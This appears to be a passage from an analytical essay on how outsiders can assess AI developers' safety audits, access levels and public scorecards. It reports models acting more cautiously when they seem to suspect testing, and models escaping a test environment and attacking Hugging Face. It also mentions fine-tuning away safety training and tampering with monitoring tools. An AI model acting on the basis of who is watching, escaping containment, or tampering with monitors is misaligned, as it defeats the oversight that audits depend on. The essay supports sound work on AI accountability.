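| Audit | Who the assessor was, what it published, and whether an announced release date moved | What the redactions hide, and what the company planned before it read the report | Whether the company would have released the same model on the same day after a different report |
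| Consultation | The questions, the final rule, and the answers if the company publishes them | Why staff accepted or rejected each proposal, and whether they had already planned the change | Whether the rule would have been the same without the public's answers |

The counterfactual test depends on what the last column describes, which executives cannot observe either. An executive who says the company would have delayed a model anyway may be sincere but is still guessing. Records of earlier plans are the best substitute for direct observation, but most are internal.

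### What to infer from clean and adverse reports

Outsiders can still learn something from an assessor's published conclusions. Suppose that facade audits, which a company keeps for appearances, come back clean 95% of the time, and substantive ones 80%. These figures are invented. Substantive audits are usually clean too, because many models deserve to pass. If an outsider starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, one clean report raises the chance that the audit is a facade only to 54%:

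$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

Five independent clean reports raise the chance that the audit is a facade from 50% to about 70%, because a facade would produce five in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a substantive audit 33% of the time (0.80⁵). A single adverse finding is more informative. Facade audits produce one 5% of the time and substantive audits 20%, so publishing one raises the chance that the audit is substantive from 50% to 80%. If the next four reports are all clean, that chance is still about 67%.

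The calculation assumes that outsiders see every report. Suppose a developer with a substantive audit publishes only a quarter of its adverse reports. Outsiders would see one after 5% of its audits (0.20 × 0.25). A developer with a facade audit might publish all of its adverse reports because the faults in them are trivial, so outsiders would also see one after 5% of its audits. An adverse report would no longer be evidence for either kind of audit. A clean report from an assessor that needs Anthropic's permission to publish is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR, which doesn't need permission.

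Companies also choose their assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but outsiders would expect a business partner to give a clean report whether or not the report was honest.

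Someone also has to decide to hold a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it had not.

Finally, the five reports may not be independent. METR wrote all five outside assessments of Anthropic described earlier, and its staff could miss the same kind of fault each time. In the extreme case, five clean reports from one assessor would provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a facade would stay at 54% instead of rising to 70%.

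### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An assessor might test the public version of a model while staff use a riskier one internally, or approve a filter that the company later loosens. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. In one real case, Anthropic's weapons classifiers were not running on contractor chats. An assessor who tested the classifiers only on the public product during that time could have approved them.

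The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues tell readers which of these errors an audit could have ruled out:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a claim it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a system, with safeguards on and off, and see a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
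| 2: moderate | At least several months. Auditors see some of the model's internal workings, read safety cases and decision records, and interview staff | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and can examine any decision, including relevant internal messages | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
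| 4: very high | Continuous. Several teams use tamper-evident records and inspect buildings at short notice | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

An assessor needs at least the second level to confirm that a company followed its own release rule, and even that would not show that the rule changed the decision.

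Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought the second level would be practical by the middle of the year. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily in the technology soon.

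METR's 11-week study of Anthropic resembled a second-level audit in its length and its use of interviews, although it examined the pace of research rather than a release. The embedded team has some of the access expected at the third level, but cannot see details of model architecture. The third level also requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit, and neither exists yet for AI developers.

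Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against the company unless it gives an adequate justification, and they cite standards for financial audits as a precedent. A company could then no longer improve its report by hiding the worst evidence. Auditors would need a fair way to settle disputes over refusals, because some protect real secrets.

### Why querying a model is not enough

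Most outside assessors have had only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts to a model and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al.) argues that this can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible prompt. If a model fails dangerously on one prompt in 100,000, an assessor who tries 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Once the model answers ten million prompts a day, it will fail about 100 times daily.

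White-box access lets an assessor see and change the model's inner workings. The assessor can then calculate, rather than guess, which small change to a prompt would bring the model closest to a forbidden answer. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using open models, whose workings they could see. Assessors can also train the model further. In several experiments, researchers used a small number of examples to remove almost all of a model's safety training, which revealed abilities that its refusals had hidden.

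Inside access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss models that tell users what they want to hear, for instance by giving liberals and conservatives different answers. An assessor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the assessor can train a second program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the program may have been too weak to find the information.

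Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Such access matters for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, where it will assess four claims reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Assessors could test the second claim largely by querying the models, but they need training data to test the first and records of what the models did inside the company to test the third.

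Some auditors think black-box access is enough. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe by a professional algorithm auditor, replies point by point to Casper and colleagues. It argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is the job of whoever repairs it. It adds that an auditor paid to fix problems would have a reason to find ones that are easy to fix. The post favors historical records of how a system treated real people over invented test cases.

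This is convincing for software that screens job applicants, because past decisions show whom it rejected. But a new AI model has no such record before its release, and developers cannot wait for historical data on catastrophes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

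That guarantee now looks doubtful. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models gave different answers depending on who they believed was asking, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they do not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this would not help anticipate new problems.

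Access has improved since 2023, but unevenly. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their release, and then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) found that outside evaluators still typically had days rather than weeks. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator with only a few days can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluator never tested.

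By November, METR's team at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI had much deeper access, but only at those two companies and on the terms described earlier. Deeper access also brings risks. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called placing auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they like. Casper and colleagues worry more about leaks, and suggest that auditors work on-site in secure rooms, much as international inspectors examine nuclear facilities.

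The three papers cited here that argue for deeper access are not fully independent of one another. Stephen Casper is an author of all three, and two have authors from Apollo Research, which carries out outside assessments of AI systems. The papers' technical arguments do not depend on who makes them, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### What a public scorecard can grade

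Scorecards try to compare companies using the public evidence. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Staff gathered public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

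Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to control AI systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

The Index works well for anything a company has to publish. Its reviewers could see from the texts that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, and criticised all four. They could also see whether a company had a safety framework. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It did not try to grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

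A company can therefore raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Five companies answered, and they took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers more to reward. The ranking is consistent with both explanations. A small change in scores would also have broken the pattern, because fifth-placed Z.ai beat sixth-placed Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points.

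The Index includes some evidence of conduct, such as models' scores on independent safety tests, reported incidents and military contracts. Reviewers used this evidence to qualify what companies had written. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The Index can use this kind of evidence only after a journalist, a court or an employee has made it public.

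OpenAI received the highest grade for risk assessment, though only a C+, partly for its wide range of outside testing. A few weeks after the Index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have learned from OpenAI's public documents how well the test environment was isolated.

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The company has a point, because anyone can download its open models and examine their inner workings, which is the access Casper and colleagues want for auditors. Companies also score better on one indicator if they stop users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once people have their own copy. However, releasing open models does not excuse Mistral from publishing a safety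 framework or answering the survey.

One indicator in the Index gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This measures a company's position on policy, not its conduct. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

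Some evidence deserves more weight because it would be hard or risky for a company to fake. A decision rule published before the results is one example, since the company cannot have fitted it to them. Apollo Research's four claims work similarly, because readers can later check whether its reports address each one. But a company can still rewrite or reinterpret its rule, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research and OpenAI did with its misalignment requirement. A rule is harder to reinterpret if it includes a number, and the Index's reviewers found that safety frameworks often do not.

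A company also takes a risk when it prints an assessor's dissent beside its own view, as Anthropic did with reviewers' doubts about its pilot sabotage report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says the exercise led the company to substantially revise its account of how models might cause harm and supported changes to its alignment practices. If so, the reviews affected more than the documents, though this is Anthropic's own claim. Published dissent is weaker evidence when the reviewer accepts the company's conclusion, because a company can tolerate criticism of only its arguments. METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research is stronger evidence because it found the case inadequate. METR published both versions of that review, with an appendix on the differences.

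When a company discloses its redactions, readers can judge how much it has hidden. In its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR considered the labels broadly fair but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It thought publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. For its study of four companies, METR stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

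A count of five redactions does not show how important the redacted passages were. It also leaves out any evidence the company never showed the assessor. A report with no redactions could come from a very open company or from one that showed the assessor nothing sensitive, so assessors should also list the requests the company refused.

Statements that carry legal liability, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, are better evidence of dates and events than of motives, and lawyers can word them vaguely. A company can also commit to a precise statement by formally attesting to it to an assessor. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation covers only the question the assessor asked, and it carries legal liability only if a contract or law provides for it.

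Employee testimony may be the hardest evidence for a company to control, because employees know about plans and arguments that never appeared in public documents. It is useful only if they can speak safely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October included having employees observe embedded evaluators at work, which would make private conversations even harder.

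Even protected employees can be mistaken, hold a grudge or know only part of the story. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for staff who reveal stolen models or computing power missing from the company's records. A bounty would give employees a reason to come forward but also to exaggerate, so an assessor would have to check their claims against the company's internal records.
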